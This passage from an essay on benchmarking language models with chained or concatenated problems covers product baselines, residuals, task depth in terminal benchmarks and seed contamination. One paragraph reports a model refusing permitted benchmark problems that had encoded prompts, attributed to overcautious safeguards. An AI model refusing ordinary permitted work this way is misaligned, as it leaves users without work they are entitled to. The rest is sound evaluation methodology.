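In their example, the agent predicted to complete all four repairs 41% of the time does so only 10% of the time. The residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative one means the agent did better than predicted.

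A tester can also find where in the chain the shortfall appears by measuring the pass rate on each part within the full task, counting only attempts in which all the earlier parts succeeded. For each part, the tester divides the separate pass rate by the pass rate within the task and takes the logarithm. The residual is the sum of these logarithms. If they were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs, the tester would examine the third repair first. The cause could still lie earlier, since a bad edit in the first repair might do no harm until the third.

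Residuals based on few attempts are very imprecise. Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance, where qᵢ is the pass rate on part i, mᵢ is the number of attempts at it, P is the observed success rate on the whole task and m is the number of attempts at the whole task:

variance ≈ Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P)/(mP)

With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole task, the variance in the example is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. The 95% range for the residual runs from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the agent could succeed anywhere from about half to a tenth as often as predicted. Most of the uncertainty comes from the whole task, because the agent completed it only five times. The formula also assumes that all attempts are independent, but the two success rates usually come from the same tasks, so Peng and colleagues recommend resampling complete tasks instead.

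### Why multiplying averages can mislead

A tester who knows only a model's average score on the seed problems might estimate its score on a chain by raising that average to the power of the chain's length. This works if the test maker draws the seeds at random, but the estimate can be far off if hard problems tend to appear together.

Suppose a model solves half of the seeds every time and the other half 60% of the time. Its average is 80%, so the shortcut predicts 41% on every set of four-problem chains.

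| How the test maker fills the chains | Correct prediction |
|---|---|
| At random | 41% |
| Four easy problems or four hard ones | (100% + 13%)/2 = 56% |
| Two easy problems and two hard ones | 36% |

If the model scored 41% on the grouped chains, the shortcut would suggest nothing was wrong, even though the model would be 15 points below the correct prediction. If it scored 36% on the evenly mixed chains, the shortcut would suggest a weakness that didn't exist. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the pass rates within each task before averaging the products.

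The reasoning gap uses the product of a model's average scores on the two sets to predict how many pairs it should solve. When both averages are high, this prediction can be only slightly too high. A model that scores 90% on both sets should solve between 80% of the pairs (if its failures never coincide) and 90% (if they always do). The formula predicts 81%, which could be nine points too low but at most one point too high, so the way the problems were paired can't explain a large shortfall.

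### Small models and pairs of school problems

In October 2024, Hosseini and colleagues found that most models they tested scored below the prediction on Compositional GSM. Across four families of models, the cheaper version's reasoning gap was two to 12 times as large as the more expensive version's. GPT-4o mini almost matched GPT-4o on the original school problems but did much worse on the pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, scored above 80% on high-school competition problems but solved fewer than 60% of the pairs.

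The lower scores came mostly from the second problem. When Hosseini and colleagues put an unrelated first problem in the prompt, models solved the second about as well as when it appeared alone. When the second problem depended on the first answer, many models did worse on it even after getting the first answer right. They often made subtle errors or overlooked details. Some models also did worse on the first problem just because a second one followed it, for example by missing a step that the word "each" called for.

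Another result suggests that the pairs measure something that the single problems don't. Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on solutions to ordinary GSM8K problems. Its scores on single problems and pairs both rose for the first 100 training steps. By 400 steps, its score on single problems had risen further, but its score on pairs had fallen.

Motwani and colleagues found even larger shortfalls in 2025. Before they trained it, Qwen-2.5-3B solved 82.79% of single GSM8K problems, which predicts 68.54% for pairs, but it solved 35.06% of the pairs. They also tested two other small models, one on competition problems from MATH.

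| Model and seeds | Single problems | Pairs, expected | Pairs, observed | Residual | Chains of three, expected | Chains of three, observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, GSM8K | 82.8% | 68.5% | 35.1% | 0.67 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 78.0% | 60.8% | 11.8% | 1.64 | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 74.0% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 0.04 | 40.5% | 29.4% | 0.32 |

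The larger model did about as well as predicted on pairs, even though the problems were harder. But this comparison doesn't show that size caused the difference, because the later problems in the GSM8K chains had different numbers from the originals, while the MATH chains kept the original problems and answers. The altered GSM8K problems might be harder than the originals, and the 82.79% doesn't include them.

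The altered second problems would have to be far harder than the originals to explain the whole shortfall. Qwen-2.5-3B solves about 83% of first problems, so its score on pairs would match the prediction only if it solved about 42% of the altered second problems when given them alone. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figure would be 15%. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, most models solved the altered problems about as often as the originals, although a less careful choice of numbers could make problems harder.

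Motwani and colleagues also show a chain on which the untrained model clearly lost track of a result. The model correctly worked out that Peter pays $20 for popsicles and ice cream. The next problem should have begun with 20 gallons of root beer, but the model divided 20 by 4 and began with 5. It made more mistakes of this kind and ended with −20 instead of 25. A single GSM8K problem would have stated the number of gallons, so it couldn't have revealed the root beer error.

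### Whether the links add difficulty

Chains are longer than single problems, and their problems are linked, so either difference could lower a model's score. To separate these effects, *R-HORIZON* tested R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model from early 2025, on sets of MATH500 problems with and without links. The model scored below the product baseline on both kinds of set, and considerably lower on the linked ones.

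Early mistakes that cause later ones can't explain this difference, because under all-or-nothing scoring a chain fails at its first mistake. Linking the problems must have made some of them harder even when the earlier answers were right.

An example in the paper shows how this can happen. A version of the model trained further on single problems received the chain that begins with the token game and Aya's walk. It correctly answered 809 for the game. But when it restated the walk problem, it left out the total time at Aya's usual speed, which it was supposed to recover from the first answer. It then concluded that there wasn't enough information.

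*R-HORIZON* counts few errors in calculating the hidden numbers and many more in solving the individual problems. But when a model loses a hidden number, the error can look like an ordinary failure to solve the problem, so the links between problems may cause more failures than this count suggests.

The order of the problems can also affect the score, even though the product baseline is the same for any order. DeepSeek-R1 and a 32-billion-parameter model did better when the hard problems came before the easy ones, but the smallest model tested, R1-Qwen-7B, gained little. *R-HORIZON* also found that models spend more of their reasoning on the early problems in a chain. This may explain the order effect, because hard problems placed first would get the extra reasoning they need.

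### One model and two competitions

The results for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of the strongest open models of mid-2025, are harder to interpret. *R-HORIZON* tested it on chains of five problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Competition | Single problems | Chains of five, expected | Chains of five, observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% | 0.04 |
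| AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% | 0.83 |

The null case predicts the fall in score on the 2024 problems almost exactly, but on the 2025 problems the model succeeds less than half as often as predicted. *R-HORIZON* attributes steeper declines to harder tasks, but the model's scores on single problems differ by only 1.4 points between the two years.

DeepSeek-R1 also scored lower than predicted on the 2025 chains. Its score of 87.3% on single problems predicts 51% on chains of five, but it scored 24.6%. The cause is therefore probably not specific to one model.

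The expected scores in the table use averages, so an unlucky choice of chains could partly explain the lower scores. Each competition supplied only 28 usable seeds, which *R-HORIZON* joined into 30 chains. The model attempted each chain 32 times, but repetition doesn't make the chains more representative.

The model fails 7.7% of single problems. If each seed appears equally often and is no harder in a chain than alone, at most 5 × 7.7%, or 38.5%, of chains can fail, even if no chain contains more than one failure. The score should therefore be at least 61.5%, or 59% if the two excluded problems were ones the model always solves. The choice of seeds alone could lower the score to 29.2% only if the problems that the model fails appeared at least 1.7 times as often as they would with every seed used equally.

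The small pool of seeds is unlikely to explain the result unless the choice of chains was far from random. If two of the 28 seeds caused all the failures, about ten of 30 random chains should contain at least one of them, give or take two or three. A score of 29.2% would require about 21 such chains.

Faulty rewriting could lower the score just as much, and it would require fewer coincidences. If replacing a number with a placeholder made five of the 28 seeds unsolvable, the expected score would fall from 67% to about 29%. This wouldn't show up in the scores on single problems, because those problems still have their original wording.

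The length limit is another possible cause. Models had up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each reply, or about 13,000 per problem in a chain of five. A model could do equally well on single problems from the two competitions but need much longer reasoning for the 2025 ones, and so run out of tokens only on the 2025 chains. The model might also be worse at long reasoning in general, as *R-HORIZON* argues, or have memorised more of the older problems.

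More tests could separate these explanations with fairly little effort. The first would be to multiply the pass rates for the actual problems in each chain. If different strong models always fail the same chains, a person should check the rewritten problems. Running the same sets of five problems without links would show whether the links affect the score, and raising the token limit would show whether the limit does. The tests could also use more than 30 chains, because 28 seeds can form nearly 12 million ordered chains of five. Until someone runs such tests, the 2025 result is weak evidence that chains reveal a new weakness in strong models.

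### Limits, instructions and unfinished replies

A shared length limit is a particular problem for concatenated questions. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that a reasoning model's accuracy should fall exponentially as problems become more complex. For two unrelated problems, this gives the product baseline. The paper also introduces LoRe-Compo, which contains 250 pairs of unrelated MATH500 problems. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight models solved both problems in only 2.0% to 19.6% of the pairs on a single attempt.

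Testing conditions must explain much of the difference between R1-Qwen-7B's scores on LoRe-Compo and in the *R-HORIZON* tests, so the LoRe-Compo scores may exaggerate how badly the model handles two problems at once. In the *R-HORIZON* tests, it solved 93.6% of MATH500 problems. If it solved paired problems as reliably as single ones, it would solve about 88% of pairs. On LoRe-Compo it solved 2.4% of pairs on one attempt, a figure that Liu and colleagues took from the earlier paper, and 15.2% when they gave it eight attempts. Yet in the *R-HORIZON* tests it solved 11.8% of chains of eight linked problems on one attempt, even though eight linked problems can't be easier than two unrelated ones.

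Liu and colleagues limited each reply to 10,240 tokens for both answers together and omitted the formatting that normally separates a user's message from the model's reply. Even when they gave each problem its own 10,240 tokens and allowed up to four attempts at the second problem, R1-Qwen-7B solved only 61.6% of the second problems. Its score on individual problems was therefore also lower in this set-up, so the 93.6% from another laboratory's set-up is the wrong number to multiply.

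Small changes to the prompt also had a large effect. Four DeepSeek models solved an average of 36.2% of second problems when the prompt left out the first problem, and 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer, even though the second problem never depended on that answer. The prompts also gave different instructions, which could account for the 21-point difference without any change in mathematical ability.

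*R-HORIZON* found that models often answered only some of the problems in a chain and then ended the reply. Whether this counts as a weakness depends on the purpose of the test. A user who needs every answer is badly served by such a model, but a tester measuring mathematical reasoning should count unfinished replies separately from wrong ones.

Refusals can distort scores even more. In Swayne's Relay-Bench, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about as well as they did on Humanity's Last Exam, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as well. Claude returned the fewest readable answers, but only one of them was wrong. Among the seven longest problems, it refused all four that had encoded prompts. Swayne blames overcautious safeguards, and if that is right, much of Claude's low score has nothing to do with joining problems.

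### Solving every step but not the whole problem

Another way to test whether models can combine what they know is to take a hard problem apart. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had GPT-5.4 Thinking divide competition problems into intermediate steps, which they call milestones. They then gave each model eight attempts at each milestone alone and eight at the full problem under each of three conditions:

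1. With no help.
2. With a list of the milestones.
3. With the milestones and their answers.

A model has a composition gap on a problem if it solves every milestone at least once but never solves the full problem, even with the milestone answers. The six models tested had such gaps on 33% to 48% of the 354 problems. A model that solves both halves of a problem, receives both answers and still fails eight times seems to lack something that the milestones don't test.

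However, a large part of the gap comes from marking. Another language model reviewed the failures and attributed 22% to 29% of them to the marking program, the answer format or a faulty answer key. After these failures were removed, gaps remained on 24% to 37% of the problems.

Wang and colleagues then retested 18 problems that they had classed as genuine failures to combine steps, using a different model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, and marking its answers by hand. Given all the milestone answers, Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 at least once. They also found faulty answer keys for five of the problems and a wrong milestone answer for another. Because the model was different, this doesn't prove that the original failures were misclassified, but it shows that a small model could solve most of the problems when given the milestone answers.

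One of the two remaining problems is a better example of a composition gap. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts but never solved the full problem, even when given both milestone answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts.

Even this doesn't show that the model could do every part separately. Wang and colleagues didn't test the last step, which combines the milestones, because its answer is essentially the answer to the full problem. Some lists of milestones also left out a necessary step. The model may therefore have failed at a difficult piece of mathematics that nobody had tested separately.

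The choice of problems also makes the gaps look more common than they are. Wang and colleagues kept only problems that an earlier version of Qwen3-8B failed in all eight attempts but whose milestones it could solve, so the figure of 33% to 48% does not apply to mathematics problems in general.

The study does suggest that composed items differ from problems that are hard to begin with. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 38 AIME problems that it had failed in an earlier round. It solved 17 when given the correct list of milestones and 5 when given a list from an unrelated problem. Adding the correct milestone answers didn't help further, and it solved 15. For these problems, much of the difficulty was in finding the right steps. A chain made from existing problems gives the model the steps in order, so it can't test whether the model can find them.

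### Newer models

Results from more recent models show that the product baseline can also predict much too low a score. In one test from *CodeWalk* (2026), models work out how quickly a program's running time grows with the size of its input. The program has up to ten stages, each processing the previous stage's output. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 68.8% on one-stage programs and 35.0% on ten-stage programs. Kimi-K3 fell from 63.8% to 38.8%.

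If each stage were a separate problem with the same pass rate as a one-stage program, GPT-5.6-Sol should have scored about 2% on ten stages. It probably did better because the test marks only the final answer, and the slowest stage usually determines how the total running time grows, so a mistake about a faster stage often doesn't change the answer. Models may also guess correctly, since only a few answers are common. Multiplying pass rates doesn't make sense here because a model doesn't have to get every stage right.

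*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also beat its predicted baseline of about 35% on 20-step computer workflows, succeeding 72.7% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to marking that skipped some intermediate checks.

Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model in the *CodeWalk* test, fell from 53.8% on one stage to 3.8% on two. Almost all of its failures were timeouts, meaning it ran out of its budget before answering. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it could have followed the program with more time.

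The clearest shortfalls therefore come from small models of 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may not share them. Testing whether they do requires chains long enough for a shortfall to show. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems that Chandra and colleagues collected. If it solves each problem of that kind 98% of the time, it should solve about 82% of chains of ten. With one attempt at each of 50 chains, only a score below about 71% would be good evidence of a weakness that did not show up on the single problems.

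## Whether a longer task is a deeper one

People want long tests because much real work consists of steps that build on earlier steps, but a test can be long without including such steps. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renames, which an agent can do in any order, with a software migration, where each stage has to fit the one before. In the migration, a programmer changes a database's layout, then the storage code that relies on it, then the interface that relies on the storage code, and finally the programs that use the interface.

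The renames involve more work, measured as the number of operations or separate stages, with 100 compared with the migration's four. The migration has more depth, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. Its depth is four, while the renames have a depth of one. Both counts depend on how the test maker divides the task. If the storage change counted as two stages, the migration would have five.

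Concatenating problems adds work but not depth. Chaining them can also add depth, and how much depends on where each later problem uses the earlier answer. Motwani and colleagues represented GSM8K problems as graphs of operations and found that they average about four sequential steps. A chain of five such problems has about 20 sequential steps if each problem needs the previous answer at its first step. If each needs it only at its last step, a solver can do the other steps beforehand, and only about eight steps have to happen in sequence. Chains of desktop tasks may add no depth, because Siu and colleagues required only that neighbouring tasks be compatible, not that one use the other's result.

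### Counting the turns a task needs

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measures depth in terminal tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands. In each turn, the agent sends a batch of commands, possibly a whole script, and then reads the output. The paper defines depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent needs the output of one to choose the commands for the next.

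More exactly, let π be a strategy for choosing commands, and let E be the set of machines that fit the instructions but differ in details such as software versions and default settings. If n(π, e) is the number of turns that strategy π needs on machine e, the depth is:

D* = min over π of (max over e in E of n(π, e))

Depth is the fewest turns that are enough whichever machine the agent meets. Without the maximum over machines, every task could have a depth of one, because some strategy would happen to contain the right script for the machine. Work, W*, is the fewest lines of commands that complete the task when the agent already knows everything about the machine. Exploring and recovering from surprises therefore count towards depth but not work.

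By this definition, one command can depend on another without adding depth, because a script can pass the result along. Huang and colleagues showed this with a chain of ten simple steps, each of which needed the previous answer. When a file listed all the steps from the start, their two models finished within three turns. When each step had to be decrypted with the previous answer, no model could finish even six steps in three turns.

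A chain of mathematics problems in one prompt is like the chain in the readable file, because the model has to reason in sequence but never has to act and observe the result. The chains in *R-HORIZON* can therefore require deep reasoning and still have a depth of one by this measure. They are a poor substitute for tasks in which an agent has to respond to its surroundings.

Nobody can try every strategy on every possible machine, so Huang and colleagues estimated depth by experiment. They told the agent its turn limit, which was 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80, and stopped it when it reached that limit. Each model had up to two attempts at each limit. The estimate, D, is the smallest limit under which either DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or GLM-5.3-Flash passed. They estimated work by counting the lines of the reference solution or, for one dataset without published solutions, the lines that a model sent.

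### Most terminal tasks are shallow

Huang and colleagues applied this test to 734 tasks from six datasets. Four are synthetic, with tasks generated by programs and language models, and two are human-curated. A task counts as solved if DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed it in at least one of two attempts without a tight limit.

| Dataset | Where the tasks come from | Tasks sampled | Solved | Solved tasks that pass within three turns | Median work, in lines |
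|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | Generated in bulk at set difficulty levels | 100 | 94 | 100% | 58 |
| FACET | Written procedures combined into one scenario | 210 | 53 | 92% | 204 |
| SETA | Human-checked material turned into tasks, then altered | 100 | 91 | 98% | 25 |
| RST | Existing tasks, each extended repeatedly | 200 | 58 | 79% | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Written by people | 39 | 37 | 89% | 44 |
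| TerminalWorld-Verified | Real terminal recordings, reviewed by people | 85 | 68 | 90% | 11 |

The model solved 296 synthetic tasks, 278 (94%) of them within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten needed only one turn, so the agent could send every command without reading any output.

The human-curated tasks were almost as shallow. Of the 105 solved, 94 (90%) passed within three turns. With so few tasks, chance could easily explain the difference from the synthetic tasks' 94%, so the audit doesn't show that people write deeper tasks than programs do. The synthetic tasks were bigger, though, with a median of 68 lines of work against 17 for the human-curated ones.

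The usual measure of length hides this, because dataset makers often report how many turns an agent took when it had more than it needed. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 11.86 turns and describes the interactions as "relatively long-horizon", but the median depth of its solved tasks is two. An agent with turns to spare looks around and checks its work. When Huang and colleagues allowed only one turn on tasks that could be done in one, the model wrote about twice as much text, replacing observation with reasoning.

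Depth helps predict which tasks are hard. Huang and colleagues compared depth estimates for the 105 human-curated tasks with other models' published pass rates, adjusting for work. Deeper tasks had lower pass rates, but the relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the remaining variation in the rankings. After they adjusted for depth, the number of turns taken without a tight limit did not help predict difficulty. Tasks with a lot of work but little depth were no harder than small, shallow ones, and only tasks high in both were notably harder.

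### What the audit can say about composition

None of the four synthetic datasets joins finished test problems while keeping their answer keys or evaluators. FACET combines existing skills, which are written procedures for AI agents, from a collection of more than 71,000. Shi and colleagues find skills that suit the same scenario and have a model work out how one could feed into another. The instructions, solution and evaluator are all new. *SETA* (2026) converts human-checked sources into tasks and then alters the tasks to adjust their difficulty, while TMax generates its tasks from scratch.

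*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (RST; Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to chaining. It started with 639 existing tasks. In each round, a model lengthens a task's solution, then updates the evaluator and instructions to match, and the new task can seed the next round. After 15 rounds, RST had 37,484 tasks.

RST is also the deepest of the six datasets. About 21% of its solved tasks need five turns or more, roughly twice the share in the human-curated sets. This falls to 15% when Huang and colleagues weight the sample to match the full dataset's mix of difficulty levels. Extending an existing task may therefore add some depth, but it mostly adds work.

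The audit may miss many deep tasks, because a task the model never solves gives no estimate. This excludes 314 of the 610 synthetic tasks, including 157 from FACET and 142 from RST. As Li and colleagues extended their tasks, the median solution grew from 67 lines to 374, and the pass rate of a strong model fell from 72% to 4%. The RST tasks that gave an estimate had a median of 119 lines, so they probably came mostly from the earlier rounds. Huang and colleagues note that runs were short even with the unsolved tasks included. But if an agent fails after ten turns, the task may still need more than ten.

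The estimate also depends on which models take the test. Huang and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 160 existing tasks, and adding it lowered the estimate for 40 of them, so another model might lower it further. Other errors can make the estimate too low. The definition requires a strategy that works on any machine fitting the instructions, but the experiment uses only one. A model that guesses that machine's settings, or remembers the task from training, can pass in fewer turns than the true depth. Some turns also have little to do with reasoning, because the test software waits at most 60 seconds before a turn ends, so a slow command can use up several.

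### Why real software creates depth

An agent can write a long script in advance only if it can predict what the machine will do. This is difficult with real software, where a version may have unexpected defaults, an old release may use different commands, or a data file may be cut short. In a system with several components, fixing one fault often exposes another. A script can handle the outcomes the agent predicted, but an unexpected error requires another turn.

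Huang and colleagues built their own tasks around such surprises. They chose 136 software environments, mostly from TerminalWorld, and had an AI agent plan a goal in each one, usually in six segments. For each segment, the agent:

1. Writes the instructions.
2. Carries out the work on the machine.
3. Writes the solution and the checks, based on what the software actually did.
4. Starts the next segment from the resulting state.

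Every segment must contain a key step at which the usual approach fails in this environment. The next segment must use something that exists only after that step. The instructions describe the result but not the obstacle.

One task involves packaging a plug-in for a private network connection. Copying the plug-in into the folder for the installed version seems to work, but the program looks in a different folder. In the next segment, an ordinary archive unpacks without an error, but the software won't run in its new location because its files still contain the old paths. The agent sees each problem only when it tries the software. The whole task has an estimated depth of 40 turns.

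DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of the 105 finished tasks. All 54 needed at least ten turns, and 44 needed at least 40. Real software alone didn't produce this depth. Huang and colleagues could also measure the original task for 35 of the environments, and 26 of those originals needed only one turn. In all 35, their new tasks needed at least 20 turns. A deep task has to make the agent encounter the surprises, and its evaluator has to detect when the agent avoids them.

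Huang and colleagues tested the links between segments of the reference solution by removing the key step from one segment and running the next. The next segment failed in 421 of 500 cases (84%). Benchmark developers could run the same test on composed problems, much as Trivedi and colleagues did for factual questions. A link adds no depth if the later problem can still be solved without the earlier result.

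Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model tested, passed 47% of the new tasks. After passing all the earlier segments of a task, it passed the next one about 88% of the time, and six such successes in a row have a probability of about 47%. But Huang and colleagues didn't run the segments separately from correct starting states, so they can't tell whether building on its own work made the model worse at each segment or the segments were simply hard.

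### Two kinds of reasoning in one scene

A model can fail to combine the parts of a problem even when the problem is short and shallow. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 260 expert-written problems with only two steps each, one needing common sense and the other a single arithmetic operation. In one problem, a garage contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and the solver is asked how many items have to go in a weatherproof cabinet for electrical items. The solver has to pick out the drill, the cords and the leaf blower, then add 1 + 3 + 1.

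Each problem comes with its two steps as separate questions. One asks which items go in the cabinet, and the other names those items and asks how many there are. Researchers can therefore directly compare solving both steps separately with solving the whole problem.

| Who answered | Common sense alone | Arithmetic alone | Both steps correct separately | Whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3% | 94.4% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
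| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| Non-expert people | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

Sixteen representative models averaged 80% on each of the two steps and 51% on the whole problem. The full set of 61 models showed a similar drop.

People showed no such drop. The human baseline comes from 45 people who each answered 12 questions without calculators or web searches. Nobody saw two questions from the same problem, so the figure for both steps combines answers from different people. People scored 82.8% on the 180 whole problems, with one answer per problem and a standard error of 2.8 points. Their slightly higher score on whole problems than on both steps could therefore be luck, but a drop as large as the models' would have been obvious.

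Alazraki and colleagues attribute the models' drop to mixing two kinds of reasoning. On two older benchmarks, one combining only factual steps and the other only arithmetic steps, the same 16 models did almost exactly as well on whole problems as on both steps separately. But mixing can't be the only cause of such drops, because Hosseini and colleagues also found them in pairs of arithmetic problems.

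Another possible cause is that AgentCoMa problems don't state their first step. In a problem about mopping the floors "where possible", the solver has to notice that the bedroom is carpeted. The separate common-sense question asks about that decision directly. Chains of existing problems state every step, but an expert who writes a single scenario from scratch can leave the connection between steps unstated.

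The 16 models had at most 141 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and included none of the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Training on chains

*R-HORIZON* suggests that chained problems need some skill that single problems don't, because training on chains raised chain scores much more than it raised single-problem scores. It trained copies of R1-Qwen-7B on single problems, pairs or chains of four, then tested them on chains of eight MATH500 problems.

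| Training | Single problems | Chains of eight, expected | Chains of eight, observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% | 1.61 |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% | 2.12 |
| Pairs | 95.4% | 69% | 21.4% | 1.17 |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% | 0.24 |

The expected scores are rough because they come from average accuracy on all 500 problems, not just those in the chains. Even so, training on chains of four removed most of the shortfall while raising the score on single problems by only one point, so the chains must have measured something that the single problems didn't. But much of what they measured was easy to train, and some of it may be a narrow skill. The model trained on pairs wrote shorter replies to sets of several problems and divided its effort among them more sensibly, which helps with chains even if its mathematics hasn't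 improved.

Gains on ordinary tests are better evidence of a general skill. Training on pairs raised the model's AIME 2024 score to 65.4%, compared with 57.9% for training on single problems. *R-HORIZON* highlights this 7.5-point gain, which amounts to about two of the competition's 30 problems. On the other three ordinary tests, training on pairs gave no average gain over training on single problems. Training on chains of four, which helped most with long chains, gave a slightly lower average on the four tests than training on single problems.

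Motwani and colleagues found broader gains when they trained Qwen-2.5-3B on GSM8K chains that gradually grew from one problem to five.

| Test | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| Tracing links between random codes in a long text | 16.0% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
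| Understanding long documents | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

The logic result is the hardest to attribute to familiarity with chained school problems. Scores fell slightly on two other tasks, geometry and a simulation game. The comparison with single-problem training is also somewhat uncertain, because the reported results for these tests don't show whether both models had the same amount of training.

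On the chains themselves, this training reduced the residual for pairs from 0.67 to about 0.23, although accuracy on single problems rose only from 82.8% to 86.0%. When Motwani and colleagues instead trained on the same range of lengths in random order, the model's score on pairs fell from 35.1% to 12.7%. They argue that gradual training taught the model to keep track of intermediate results. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in its training, the gradually trained model also solved more problems than the single-problem version, even when both had 128 attempts.

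Training experiments on terminal tasks haven't yet shown whether depth matters. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on runs from their deep tasks and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 2.6% to 4.9%. Li and colleagues trained a larger model on their mostly shallow RST tasks and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 8.2 points. The models and training methods differ too much for a fair comparison, and neither team compared training on deep tasks with training on an equal amount of shallow ones. Most of the Terminal-Bench tasks in the audit were also shallow, so the benchmark is poorly suited to detecting a benefit from depth.

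A fairer experiment would adapt a design by Peng and colleagues, who suggest building shallow and deep tasks from stages that an agent passes equally often when each is tested alone. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each set and test both on long tasks written by people. Until then, anyone using chains to compare models needs to know whether either developer trained on chains, because such training more than quadrupled R1-Qwen-7B's score on chains while barely changing its ability to solve single problems.

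## Memorised problems and shortcuts

A model trained on chains learns the format of the test. It may also have seen the seed problems, because most seeds come from old public benchmarks. The third premise of the argument for composition is that memorisation distorts scores on composed items no more than on newly written ones.

A model can memorise an answer, a method or a format. A model that has seen the bus problem (12 rows of 4 seats) may remember the answer, 48. It may have learned to multiply rows by seats, which works for any bus. Or it may have learned only the format, a short story that ends with a numerical question. A model can recall an answer without being able to solve the problem. Knowing a method is closer to what an arithmetic test should measure, though in a hard competition problem, finding the method may be most of the difficulty.

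| What the model has learned | Concatenation | Answer-preserving chaining | Answer-changing chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Still correct | Still correct | Still correct for the first problem only |
| The method | Still works | Still works | Still works |
| The format | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |

The bottom row holds only until developers train on composed problems.

### How much of the seed sets models can recite

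*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models, which can continue a text but have not been trained as assistants. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, and had to keep writing after answering. Some models then wrote out other items from the same test set. The paper counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the stored answer, and neither was in the prompt.

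| Source of seeds | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MATH500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Contamination therefore depends heavily on both the model and the seeds. Chains of GSM8K problems would be a poor way to compare ERNIE with DeepSeek. The zeros for MATH500 are reassuring but do not rule out contamination, because a model can memorise an answer without being able to reproduce the question word for word.

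### Answers that stay valid and links that leak

Answer-preserving chaining keeps memorised answers valid by design. In the chain of four competition problems from *R-HORIZON*, the correct answers are still the original 809, 204, 721 and 321. A model that remembers all four can write them down without calculating any of the hidden numbers, and all-or-nothing scoring gives it full credit.

The links can also reveal answers that the model hasn't memorised. The prompt defines the missing number of hours in Aya's walk as the first answer minus 805. A model that has memorised the original wording, where the number is 4, can add 805 to get 809, the answer to the token game, without analysing the game. The other two links reveal the answers 204 (54 + 150) and 721 (1 + 720) in the same way.

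A model that remembers the wording of the last three problems, but none of the answers, therefore has to solve only the last one. Joining the problems makes contamination worse in this case, because remembering the wording wouldn't help at all if a tester set the four problems separately.

A solver can sometimes use the link between the problems without having memorised anything. The hidden number is how many hours Aya's outing takes at her usual speed, so it must be more than the 2 hours and 24 minutes she takes at the faster speed. It must also be less than six, or the equations would give her a negative amount of time in the coffee shop. Since the hidden number is whole, it can only be 3, 4 or 5, which give final answers of about 168.3, exactly 204 and about 235.7 minutes. The competition requires a whole-number answer, so the hidden number is 4 and the answer to the token game is 809.

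*ReverseMath* (2026) creates new test problems by hiding a number in an existing mathematics problem, supplying the original answer and asking for the hidden number. A language model first checks that there is only one solution. In a chain, a model that remembers only the answer 204 could work backwards in the same way to find the 4, and then the 809.

A test maker could make the links reveal less information about the first answer. The prompt could define the missing hours as the remainder when the first answer is divided by 5, which is also 4. A model that knew the 4 could then infer only that the first answer ends in 4 or 9. However, a wrong first answer such as 804 would also lead to the right number of hours.

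### Right answers after wrong ones

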